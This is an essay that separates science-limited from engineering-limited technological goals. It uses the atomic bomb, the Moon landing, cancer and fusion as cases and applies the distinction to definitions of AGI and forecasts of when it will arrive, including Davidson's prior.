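# Science-limited and engineering-limited goals, and which kind artificial general intelligence is

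## What separates missing science from missing engineering

Physicists understood nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, by the end of the 1930s. The Manhattan Project, an enormous American wartime programme, used that understanding to build an atomic bomb in 1945.

In 1971 President Richard Nixon called for the same kind of concentrated effort against cancer, and signed a law that greatly increased research funding. Half a century later doctors could cure several cancers but had no general cure, because nobody understood the biology well enough to design one.

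The two efforts illustrate two kinds of technological goal, which differ in whether the people pursuing them have the governing principle. A governing principle is knowledge of cause and effect good enough to say, before building, what kind of design will reach the goal and roughly at what scale. A goal is science-limited if reaching it requires a governing principle that nobody has discovered at the time people are pursuing it. A goal is engineering-limited if people know the governing principles when they set out, and what remains is design, materials, money and labour.

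The distinction matters most to anyone considering a crash programme, a heavily funded effort to reach one goal quickly. In *Moonshot Science*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2016) asked why some of these programmes succeed and others fail. They count the atomic bomb, the Moon landings, AIDS drugs and the sequencing of the human genome among the successes, and the cancer effort of the 1970s as the failure. In each success, they argue, earlier researchers had already worked out the basic science, so the new money could go into engineering. That seems broadly right, but a useful distinction has to sort goals beforehand. Casadevall and Fang knew how every project had ended, and it is easy to conclude after a success that the science had been ready.

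The classification also needs a date, because a goal can change from one kind to the other. The atomic bomb was a science-limited goal in 1932, when nobody had discovered fission, and an engineering-limited one ten years later. Parts of a broad goal can change at different times, so "a cure for cancer" includes goals of both kinds. *Mission Possible?*, a look back at the 1971 National Cancer Act by the cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering, lists testicular cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma as diseases that doctors can cure even after they have spread, and metastatic melanoma as curable in more than half of cases.

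### Three working tests

Three questions help to place a goal before anyone knows how it will turn out:

1. Can people tell from known theory which designs will work?
2. Can they list the remaining tasks, so that finishing the list would mean reaching the goal?
3. Would a failure point to a bad build, or to a gap in understanding?

Finding an antibody treatment for SARS, a new coronavirus disease that spread from Asia in 2003, was an engineering-limited goal on all three counts. Researchers knew what kind of design to look for, because decades of work had taught them how antibodies, proteins of the immune system, latch on to a virus and stop it infecting cells, and how to manufacture copies of a single chosen antibody. The tasks were easy to list: identify the virus, read its genome, find an antibody that blocks it, produce the antibody in quantity, and try it in patients. According to Casadevall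 and Fang, researchers had the full genome within weeks of identifying the virus, and neutralising human antibodies within months. If one candidate had failed to block the virus, they would sensibly have concluded that it was the wrong antibody, without doubting that antibodies neutralise viruses. Quarantine and isolation contained the outbreak within months, however, and the speed of the laboratory work doesn't prove that the antibodies would have cured patients.

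Teaching every child to read appears to be a science-limited goal. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, two scholars of science policy, compared it with vaccination in a 2008 article in *Nature*, which Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises. They found that no teaching method had achieved lasting or widespread dominance, and saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective even over a century. When a reading programme fails, researchers cannot easily tell whether the cause was the teacher, the teaching hours, the child's home or the theory. This difficulty is a fair sign that a scientific principle is missing.

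Sarewitz and Nelson had three rules for where research money brings quick progress. The technology must embody most of the cause-and-effect link between problem and solution, as a vaccine does. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. And the research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. The rule about a core includes cases that a strict test for theory would exclude, such as the first vaccine, which came from trial and folk wisdom without a theory of immunity. The rule about criteria makes explicit an assumption behind the three tests, that people agree on what reaching the goal would look like. People agreed on this for the bomb, but they do not agree on it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose working definition here is software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.

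### Fundamental laws and governing principles

According to Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push*, Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared the 1971 cancer effort to a Moon landing attempted without Newton's laws of gravity. The comparison conveys how much science was missing but misidentifies which science. Cancer researchers in 1971 already had the fundamental laws, because tumours obey ordinary chemistry, chemistry follows from quantum mechanics, and physicists had known the relevant equation since the 1920s.

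*The Theory of Everything*, a 2000 paper by the physicists Laughlin and Pines, explains why having the Schrödinger equation answers so few questions about matter. The equation describes how electrons and atomic nuclei behave, and so covers air, water, rocks and people. Its only inputs are measured quantities: the charge and mass of the electron, the charges and masses of the nuclei, and Planck's constant. Its solutions match experiment in minute detail for isolated atoms and small molecules, but nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles.

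The obstacle is memory. If a computer needs N numbers to represent the quantum state of one particle, it needs N^k numbers for k particles. If N is 100, ten particles take 10^20 numbers and twenty take 10^40. A single protein has thousands of atoms, so a computer can't store its full quantum state this way.

Chemists get round the barrier with approximations, but Laughlin and Pines point out that these depend on experiments and are least reliable where experiments are scarce and the behaviour has no precedent, which is where an inventor would most want them. Laughlin and Pines dismiss as absurd the idea of using the equation to predict what a protein does or how a brain behaves. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of proteins, but it learned to do so from shapes that experimenters had already measured, without solving the equation. Even when physicists know the relevant laws,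 explaining a phenomenon can take decades. They had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold metals, about thirty years before anyone managed to.

To reach a goal, designers need a principle at the level where they work. For chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, that principle was that one abnormal enzyme drives the disease. Nobody derived this finding from quantum mechanics. The drug imatinib blocks the enzyme, and *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* counts the drug among the impressive successes of the decades after 1971. Spaceflight is unusual because Newton's laws were fundamental physics that engineers could also use directly to compute a trajectory. Craig Thompson, when he was president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, drew the same contrast between Apollo and cancer, saying that NASA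 had all the physics it needed when it planned the missions.

This difficulty is greatest for minds. A brain obeys known physics, and a programmer can write down every addition and multiplication that an artificial neural network performs. But nobody can work out from these facts what kind of network, at what scale, would match a person across all cognitive work.

### "A Manhattan Project away"

If AGI is science-limited now and one day becomes engineering-limited, people might not notice the change. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas ask how one could tell when AGI is "a Manhattan Project away", meaning near enough that a huge injection of money would finish the job within several years. They call that stage the runway. For scale, they note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, equivalent to some $80 billion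 a year when they wrote.

Money alone does not make up for missing science. Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had devoted 40% of its GDP to the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to allocate the funds. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts that separate teams could work on, such as isotope separation, metallurgy and the shaped explosives that compress the bomb's core. Levin and Maas borrow the term "surface area" for how readily people can divide a problem and work on the parts at the same time. They propose six signs that would indicate that the surface area of AGI has grown large enough for a crash programme.

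| Sign | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Listed sub-problems | Researchers can name problems that, solved separately, would add up to AGI |
| Production function | Measurements show how performance improves with computing power, data and training time |
| Capital intensity | Progress depends more on things money can buy, such as hardware, than on rare insights |
| Parallelism | Researchers have several approaches to each likely bottleneck, so one failure does not stop the work |
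| Feedback speed | Researchers can test an idea quickly and try again |
| Behaviour of key actors | Laboratories seek and attract far larger budgets, or governments abruptly turn nationalistic about AI research |

The list of sub-problems is the same as the second working test, and it deserves the most weight because the other signs could all be present while a principle was still missing. For example, spending might quickly and predictably improve results on every task that researchers measure but do nothing for some ability that nobody knows how to build.

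Levin and Maas thought it most likely that a runway would appear one day but had not appeared yet. They allowed that the field might already be on it, if enlarging the language models of 2020 would be enough. They also described a future with no runway, in which a single theoretical discovery turns existing machines into AGI almost at once. AGI would then remain science-limited almost until it arrived. They considered this surprising, since the most comparable precedents, among them the bomb, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, all took large-scale engineering. But those precedents are all megaprojects, so they cannot show how often one good idea is enough to reach a goal.

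They used people's behaviour to judge whether the runway had been reached. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and almost no leading researcher described AGI as fully theorised. Funding on that scale has since arrived. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) that the term had steered trillions of dollars in investment. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after its largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

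By this sign, the answer has plainly changed since 2020. It is unclear how much this proves, because investors can expect a good return from products well short of AGI, and they can also be wrong. Levin and Maas give the example of the American defence research agency DARPA, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what people would now call AGI. DARPA had misjudged how much of the science was in place.

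### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, by the forecaster Davidson, defines AGI economically, as a program or set of programs that can match any person at virtually every cognitive task and costs no more than paying a person to do the work. A collection of narrower systems working together would qualify. This definition makes the three tests fairly easy to apply. A developer can list the kinds of work people do, find the ones that present systems do badly or too expensively, and build or train something for each. Making a working method cheaper is familiar engineering. Some tasks may still be beyond every known method, but the definition doesn't require one principle that explains them all, so AGI in this sense looks closer to an engineering-limited goal.

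Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses a more demanding definition. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he described a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He included devising a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, founding a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and matching the physical skill of elite athletes. He also treated the ability to learn across any domain as close to a defining feature. Nobody can write a list of tasks that together amount to Einstein's ability. If a system fails to produce a new theory of physics, its developers cannot readily tell whether it needed more training or whether their whole method cannot produce one. AGI in this sense looks science-limited, and Hassabis leaned towards thinking that one or two big breakthroughs were still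 missing.

The two definitions are closer than they first appear. Devising general relativity is a cognitive task, and Einstein was a human, so Davidson's definition, read literally, also requires it, unless it is one of the exceptions that "virtually" allows. Much of the disagreement over which kind of goal AGI is concerns how many exceptions to allow, and whether invention at Einstein's level can be one of them. The working definition keeps Davidson's "virtually", omits the condition about price, and doesn't require athletic skill.

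Under a loose enough definition, AGI may already exist. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with language, and has argued since 2023 that the large language models of that time already qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. If either is right, no scientific principle was missing. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness sets a stricter standard. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from less reading, whereas present models are trained on most of the internet. His standard makes efficient learning part of the goal, so training a larger model on more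 text would not be enough to meet it.

Someone can class AGI as science-limited and still expect it soon. In January 2026 Hassabis put it five to ten years away. By October he had moved his forecast to 2028 or perhaps 2029, with several technical limits still to overcome, as 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported. His standard for AGI remained high. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports the same shortened forecast and Hassabis's proposal for an "Einstein Test" of whether a system has reached AGI.

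## How the bomb, the moon landing, cancer and fusion sort

The atomic bomb, the Moon landing, a cure for cancer and fusion power are good test cases because, unlike with AGI, people largely agreed on what success would look like. The history of each can show what researchers knew at the start, what they had to learn along the way, and how long it took.

### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons split its nuclei into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that each split released an enormous amount of energy. Physicists soon found that it also released more neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, Enrico Fermi had produced fission in 1934 without recognising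 it. Physicists had had good enough equipment for years but lacked the idea that a nucleus could split in two.

Fission did not lead straight to a bomb, because natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to keep going in a solid block. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, a slightly lighter isotope that splits much more readily. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, asked what a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would do.

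Such a lump explodes if it is large enough for fission to produce neutrons faster than they escape through the surface. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, assumed that each fission released 2.3 neutrons, and found that the smallest explosive sphere would have a radius of 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They put that distance at 2.6 cm, which made the critical radius 2.1 cm. With a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the critical mass was

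(4/3) × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams.

They also described the design of the bomb, which would contain two pieces, each too small to explode, and a mechanism to bring them together fast. A plant with about 100,000 separating tubes would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day.

Before anyone had separated a gram of uranium-235, Frisch and Peierls could describe the kind of design that would work and estimate its scale. The Hiroshima bomb used that kind of design, but their estimate of the scale was badly wrong. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern critical mass as about 46 kg, some 77 times their figure, and attributes the error to an overestimate of how readily uranium-235 undergoes fission. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so underestimating the radius by a factor of about four was enough to produce an error that large. The mistake mattered more for the factory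 than for the bomb, because the plant they imagined would have made 600 grams in six days but needed about fifteen months to make 46 kg.

Frisch and Peierls said that they were unsure of the critical size, and that measurements on a small separated sample would settle it. They called this the only uncertainty, which was a little too confident. A bomb also needs fast neutrons to split uranium-235, and nobody had an enriched sample to test this on. Gosling calls this the crucial question at the time, and Frisch and Peierls answered it with a simple theoretical argument that turned out to be correct. So in 1940 the bomb was still partway between a science-limited and an engineering-limited goal.

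The Manhattan Project pursued a second fuel, plutonium, alongside uranium-235, because nobody could be sure either would work. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so the chemical company DuPont built reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make it from uranium-238. The first, the B Reactor, achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction on 26 September 1944, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford*. On 28 September its power suddenly fell, and it eventually shut down. The Department of Energy says the physicists had not expected this.

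The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as a target area, measured in barns. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview* (1986) that the physicist John Wheeler had worried about this kind of poisoning beforehand. Wheeler had calculated that a fission product would be a serious problem only above about 150,000 barns, three times the highest value then known for any nucleus. The value for xenon-135 turned out to be about 3.5 million barns.

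Spare capacity saved the reactor. *The Manhattan Project* reports that the physicists' calculations called for about 1,500 channels of fuel, but DuPont had built 2,004, which some scientists had complained was too cautious. Bankoff (2004), a former Hanford engineer, recalled in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that when the operators loaded the extra channels, the power levelled out at around 1,950, leaving very few to spare. Nobody could have predicted the xenon figure from theory, but once the reactor failed, Wheeler needed only a short calculation to identify the cause.

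Plutonium then presented a harder problem. The bomb designers at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, had planned to fire one piece of it into another along a gun barrel, as they would with uranium. But some plutonium left in a reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, whose nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons. Those neutrons would start the chain reaction too early, and the pieces would melt before they met. Physicists had expected some spontaneous fission, but according to Bernstein (2007), in *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission*, they were surprised by how much plutonium-240 the reactor-made material contained.

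Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944 and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Frisch and Peierls had noted in their 1940 memorandum that the critical radius shrinks in proportion as density rises. Doubling the density therefore cuts the critical mass to a quarter, which is why implosion could work. But early tests had failed to produce a symmetrical squeeze. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in late 1943 that much higher speeds would help, but the Department of Energy says that implosion still looked unlikely to succeed in the summer of 1944. The laboratory reorganised itself around the problem that July, and exploded an implosion device in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945.

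The bomb still looks mostly like an engineering job despite these surprises. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023) says that this was not routine engineering and that the science had many gaps. But the discoveries about xenon and plutonium-240 supplied missing measurements and left the theory of fission intact. The theory also explained why the plutonium gun design would fail and what a replacement had to achieve. The uranium bomb is even stronger evidence that the work was engineering, because Los Alamos had only enough uranium-235 for one bomb and was so sure of the design that the first full test was the attack on Hiroshima. The work took a little over six and a half years from the discovery of fission to Trinity.

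### The Moon landing

A small NASA group judged a Moon landing feasible before President Kennedy committed the country to it. The group, led by George Low, NASA's chief of manned space flight, submitted its plan on 7 February 1961 (reprinted in NASA's *Project Apollo*). It believed that "no invention or breakthrough" was necessary for safe flight to the Moon, and it expected a landing between 1968 and 1970. Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969.

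Low's group could be this definite because it could list what the spacecraft had to do. It could calculate from mechanics the speeds the spacecraft had to reach, and so the size of launcher it needed. A craft returning from the Moon would enter the atmosphere with twice the kinetic energy of one returning from a low orbit, so the group could say what its heat shield had to withstand and which experiments would check the estimates. It expected to have the basic information within three to five years. The effects of spaceflight on the human body were less certain. In a talk the previous July, Low had said that nobody yet knew whether people could function for long in weightlessness, and that shielding a crew against a major solar flare might be impractically heavy.

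The plan was less reliable about method and cost. Low's group considered refuelling a spacecraft in Earth orbit or flying straight to the Moon on a giant rocket. NASA instead sent down a small lander that then rejoined the main spacecraft in lunar orbit. The group put the cost at about $7 billion, but by mid-April NASA's new administrator was telling Congress to expect $20 billion to $40 billion, according to NASA's *Chariots for Apollo*. Some engineers at NASA's Langley laboratory could not at first believe that Kennedy was serious about his deadline, according to the NASA monograph *Enchanted Rendezvous*.

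The main engine, the F-1, came closest to proving the group wrong. Five F-1s, each with a thrust of 1.5 million pounds, lifted the Saturn V rocket. An injector at the top of each engine's combustion chamber sprayed in fuel through 3,700 holes and liquid oxygen through 2,600. In early versions, the burning could become unstable and would stay unstable until the engineers cut off the propellants. The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, had hoped to enlarge the injector of a smaller engine but found that this would not work. Instability destroyed an entire F-1 on 28 June 1962 and two more within about seven months.

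In November 1962 Wernher von Braun, who directed the rocket work, explained the difficulty in a memo to NASA headquarters, quoted in the online edition of NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023). After ten years of research, he wrote, nobody adequately understood how combustion became unstable, so designers had no criteria for avoiding it. They had to use trial and error, and a solution for one engine usually did not work for another. The injector therefore failed the test of whether known theory can pick out the designs that will work.

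Rocketdyne solved the problem by testing. It ran about 2,000 tests on 210 injector designs, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*. Engineers set off small bombs inside the running engine to disturb the combustion, then timed how long it took to settle. In early trials the instability lasted more than 1,600 milliseconds, but the successful design recovered in under 100. Some of the changes that made the difference look trivial, such as wider fuel holes and different angles for the jets. NASA approved the injector in January 1965. Two years later, Rocketdyne's head of propulsion engineering admitted that the causes of the instability were still not completely understood.

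This is practice ahead of theory, which means reaching a goal by trial and measurement without knowing why the method works. A missing explanation makes a goal science-limited only if nobody can reach the goal without it. Researchers at Princeton contributed theory, but the engineers did not have to wait for a full explanation, because they could tell at once whether a design had worked. Without the bombs, they would have needed hundreds of firings to catch instability by chance.

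### Cancer

In his State of the Union speech in January 1971, Nixon asked the country to turn the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" against cancer. He signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December that year.

Many leading scientists opposed the programme. Benno Schmidt, the investment banker who chaired the Senate's advisory panel on it, recalled in 1995, in remarks quoted by Memorial Sloan Kettering, that they feared it would take money from other research and waste it on applied work for which nobody had the fundamental knowledge. He was speaking more than twenty years later, but he had little reason to flatter the scientists, who had been criticising him. Brickley's *The 21st Century War on Cancer* reports that John Cairns, a microbiologist and another early critic, thought the programme put too much hope in treatment and too little effort into epidemiology,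 the study of who gets a disease and why.

Vice President Joseph Biden revived Nixon's comparison in 2016 when he announced a "Cancer Moonshot". About half a century after Nixon's speech, Craig Thompson said that landing on the Moon was mainly a spectacular feat of engineering, whereas nobody understood enough of the basic science of cancer to engineer a solution. The F-1 shows that he slightly overstated how well the physics of Apollo was understood, but he was right about the larger difference. Rocketdyne needed one injector that would stabilise quickly and could let failed designs blow up on a test stand, while cancer researchers faced many diseases and ultimately had to test every treatment in patients.

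Schmidt rejected the scientists' criticism because his panel had known that basic research had to come first. Later events partly support him. The Act failed as a crash programme to find the cure politicians had promised, but it did very well as funding for biology. Much of the money went into cell and molecular biology, and within ten years of the Act Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had discovered the first cancer-causing genes in our own cells. By the Act's fiftieth anniversary, about a third of cancer patients were receiving some form of immunotherapy, which turns the immune system against tumours and which only a few researchers had hoped for in 1971. Thompson prefers to call the Act an investment that has paid dividends.

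Averaging all this into one verdict on "cancer" would hide the most useful part, which is how differently the separate goals turned out.

| Goal | What opened the way | Kind of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cure testicular cancer that has spread | Cisplatin, a platinum compound whose effect on cells a researcher noticed by accident in the 1960s | Practice ahead of theory |
| Control chronic myeloid leukaemia | The discovery that one abnormal enzyme drives the disease, and then a drug to block it | Science-limited until that discovery, engineering-limited after it |
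| Cure melanoma that has spread | The discovery of molecular brakes on immune cells, and then antibodies that release them | Science-limited in 1971, much less so now |
| Prevent most lung cancer | Evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes it | Neither, since the obstacles were habit and politics |
| Cure pancreatic cancer that has spread | Nothing yet, for most patients | Still science-limited |

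Lung cancer supports Cairns's view, because epidemiologists could show how to prevent most cases long before biologists could explain in detail how smoke turns a cell cancerous. Testicular cancer suggests that the objectors of 1971 were not entirely right, because doctors learned to cure it largely by trying drugs on patients. Nobody could have predicted which cancers could be cured this way.

### Fusion power

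Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Physicists knew the reaction well by the early 1950s, and in November 1952 American weapons designers used a fission bomb to heat and compress the fuel, setting off a large fusion explosion. A power station must control the same reaction without destroying the machine around it.

John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out in 1955 what that would take. Fuel hot enough to fuse is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have come apart into nuclei and electrons, and it loses heat all the time. In the modern version of Lawson's criterion, the plasma keeps itself hot if fusion heats it at least as fast as it cools:

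(n²/4) × R × E ≥ 3nT/τ

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, half deuterium and half tritium. R measures how readily they react at temperature T, expressed in units of energy, and E is the energy each reaction leaves in the plasma. The confinement time, τ, is how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. At about 170 million degrees, nτ has to reach roughly 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would therefore need a confinement time of about two seconds.

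Lawson's criterion defines a target but not a method for reaching it. Designers have to supply τ themselves, and in the 1950s nobody could calculate it for a real machine. Theory at the time predicted that magnetic fields would hold plasma well, but instabilities and turbulence let the plasma escape and take its heat with it. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had very probably achieved fusion in hot plasma. They withdrew the claim within months, after finding that the neutrons they had detected came from particles accelerated by instabilities. They did not yet understand how the plasma behaved, and building ZETA better would not have fixed that.

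Much of the later progress came from experiment. In 1969 a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed that a Soviet doughnut-shaped device, the tokamak, held plasma at about ten million degrees. In 1982 researchers at Garching, in Germany, accidentally found a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled the confinement time, which no theory had predicted. The designers of ITER, a huge international tokamak under construction in France, chose its size with the help of a formula fitted to measurements from earlier machines. Like Rocketdyne, fusion researchers were working ahead of theory, but Rocketdyne could try another injector within weeks, while a new tokamak takes years to build.

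The first laboratory ignition came from a different method. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers crush a small capsule of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. The laboratory had aimed to reach ignition by 2012 but missed that target because the capsules yielded far less energy than its simulations had predicted. On 5 December 2022, it put 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot.

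At the end of 2026 there was no fusion power plant. Under the schedule ITER's managers announced in 2024, the machine will not run on deuterium and tritium until 2039, and it will not generate electricity even then. A plant also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to breed its own tritium. These look more like engineering problems than confinement did in 1958, although nobody has run a machine that would show whether they are. Fusion power was plainly science-limited when Lawson set his target more than seventy years ago, and it may now be only partly science-limited.

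### The hindsight problem

The four goals were harder to sort at the time than they appear in this account, and some very good judges got them wrong. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed practical atomic power as "moonshine", and Gosling notes that Einstein and Niels Bohr were also doubtful. They had a sound reason, since the charged particles that physicists then fired at nuclei hit one only about once in a million tries, but fission was discovered less than six years later. According to NASA, Donald Hornig, one of the president's science advisers, reportedly thought early in 1961 that the F-1 might be too big to work.

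Experts have also been too optimistic. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. From 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then head of America's National Cancer Institute, repeatedly said the country could eradicate cancer as a threat by 2015. Aberlin presents this forecast alongside Nixon's in *Shooting for the Moon*.

Frisch and Peierls and Low's group did better. Unlike Nixon and Bhabha, they could describe a particular device, give numbers for it, and name the measurements that might prove them wrong. That is some evidence that a person can apply the distinction in advance. It would be stronger if they had foreseen the problems that nearly stopped them, but the xenon, the plutonium-240 and the F-1's instability don't appear in their documents as threats to the whole enterprise.

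People tend to classify a surprise as a science or an engineering problem by how it ended. Bankoff pointed out that if the xenon had overwhelmed the Hanford reactor even with every channel full, the reactor would have been inoperable behind its thick shielding. Historians might then describe plutonium production in 1944 as an attempt to build a factory before the physics was ready. Similarly, if the Moon programme had failed, von Braun's 1962 memo could have been used to explain why, since it admitted that nobody understood the central problem after a decade of research. Because the engine worked, the science he said was missing came to be seen as an engineering difficulty.

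The reverse could have happened with cancer. Doctors were already curing some leukaemias with combinations of drugs in 1971, and cisplatin would soon do the same for testicular cancer. If the common tumours had been equally vulnerable, Nixon's comparison would now look shrewd, and the scientists who opposed him would look like Hornig. The outcome depended on the biology of the tumours, which neither side knew. Four famous goals can't show how often such judgements are right. To find out, we would have to check many goals, including those that have no written history.

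## What each kind implies for how long a goal takes

Whether a goal is science-limited or engineering-limited greatly affects how well anyone can predict when people will reach it, even if the average time is the same. For example, two projects might both take thirty years on average, but one consists of thirty known tasks and the other needs three discoveries.

### Thirty tasks or three discoveries

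Suppose a team has to finish thirty tasks one after another. Each takes a year on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of half a year. The average total is thirty years. If a delay to one task has no bearing on the others, the standard deviation of the total is

√(30 × 0.5²) ≈ 2.7 years.

The team has an 80% chance of finishing between about 26.5 and 33.5 years after it starts. The range is this narrow because slow tasks and quick ones largely cancel out.

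The other project needs three discoveries, which also have to come one after another. The simplest model of waiting for a discovery is an exponential wait, in which the chance of making it in the next month stays the same however long people have been looking. If each wait averages ten years, the three together average thirty. The chance that researchers have made all three by year t is

1 − e^(−t/10) × (1 + t/10 + (t/10)²/2).

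| | Thirty tasks | Three discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 30 years | 30 years |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 years | 17.3 years |
| Middle 80% of outcomes | 26.5 to 33.5 years | 11 to 53 years |
| Chance of finishing within 15 years | Practically none | 19% |
| Chance of taking more than 45 years | Practically none | 17% |

The project that needs discoveries has almost a one-in-five chance of finishing in half the average time. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a goal needs new science and that it may be reached soon, as Hassabis does about AGI. A narrow range of dates for such a goal is harder to justify.

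After twenty years, the engineers have probably finished about twenty tasks and can forecast the remaining ten years to within a year or two. The scientists have about a one in seven chance of not having made even the first discovery by then, and if they haven't, they still have thirty years to wait on average. This example exaggerates how little people learn from failure, since a failed experiment usually rules something out. But researchers can be very close to a discovery without any sign of it, as Fermi was to fission in 1934.

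Many real goals involve both sorts of waiting. Suppose a goal requires one discovery with an average wait of ten years, followed by twenty of the one-year tasks. The average is again thirty years, and the standard deviation is √(10² + 20 × 0.5²), or about 10.2 years. The discovery alone has a standard deviation of 10 years, so predicting the length of all twenty tasks perfectly would hardly improve the forecast.

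The engineers' standard deviation of 2.7 years is unrealistically low because it holds only if the tasks are independent. In a real project, a budget cut or a shortage of one material can delay every task at once. If the durations of any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3 (where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together), the standard deviation grows to 8.5 years.

Overruns cause a different error. If every task takes 50% longer than planners expected, the average total is 45 years, with a standard deviation of only about 4. Anyone who trusted the original plan would have been very confident in the wrong date. Planners also leave out tasks that nobody has thought of, such as overcoming the xenon at Hanford.

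More money can often make up for delays to known tasks, because managers know what to buy. If the thirty tasks can run as three parallel lines of ten, the project takes about eleven years, since it ends when the slowest line does. Some tasks have to wait for others, which limits how much time this can save. Low's group at NASA predicted the date of the Moon landing well and its cost badly, as one would expect of a project that could spend more to make up for delays.

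Money could in principle speed up discoveries even more. If ten groups search independently, each with the same chance of success as the original one, the average wait falls from ten years to one. But the groups must look in different places, and at least one must look in the right place. Suppose there is an even chance that every approach now in use is a dead end, and that a better idea would then take ten years on average to turn up, however much anyone spends. Ten times the money then cuts the average wait only from ten years to five and a half. Half the time the extra money achieves nothing, as would probably have happened if it had been spent on building an atomic bomb in 1932.

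### Davidson's prior

The calculation for three discoveries used a known average of ten years, but nobody has such a figure for a discovery that has not happened yet. In March 2021 Davidson published a way to forecast AGI without one. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI research and that it has not yet produced AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

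The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened on all of N occasions, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen next time is (N + 1)/(N + 2). His example was whether the sun will rise tomorrow. By the end of 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without reaching AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a 65/66 chance that they will also fail in the next year. It gives about a 20% chance that they will reach AGI by 2036.

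Davidson rejected that figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year probability to 99%.

To fix this, Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, 1/X, which is the chance of success one gives the first year of serious effort before seeing any failures. He chose it by looking at comparable goals. The number of "virtual successes" controls how fast failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year after f failures is 1/(X + f), so a hundred failures reduce 1/100 to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, they would reduce it only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one, to 1/1,100. Davidson found that the estimate fell too slowly with ten and too quickly with a tenth,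 and mostly used one.

The chance of success over several years follows from multiplying the chances of failure. The chance that the next n years all fail is

(X+f−1)/(X+f) × (X+f)/(X+f+1) × … × (X+f+n−2)/(X+f+n−1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (X+f−1)/(X+f+n−1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

n/(X + f + n − 1).

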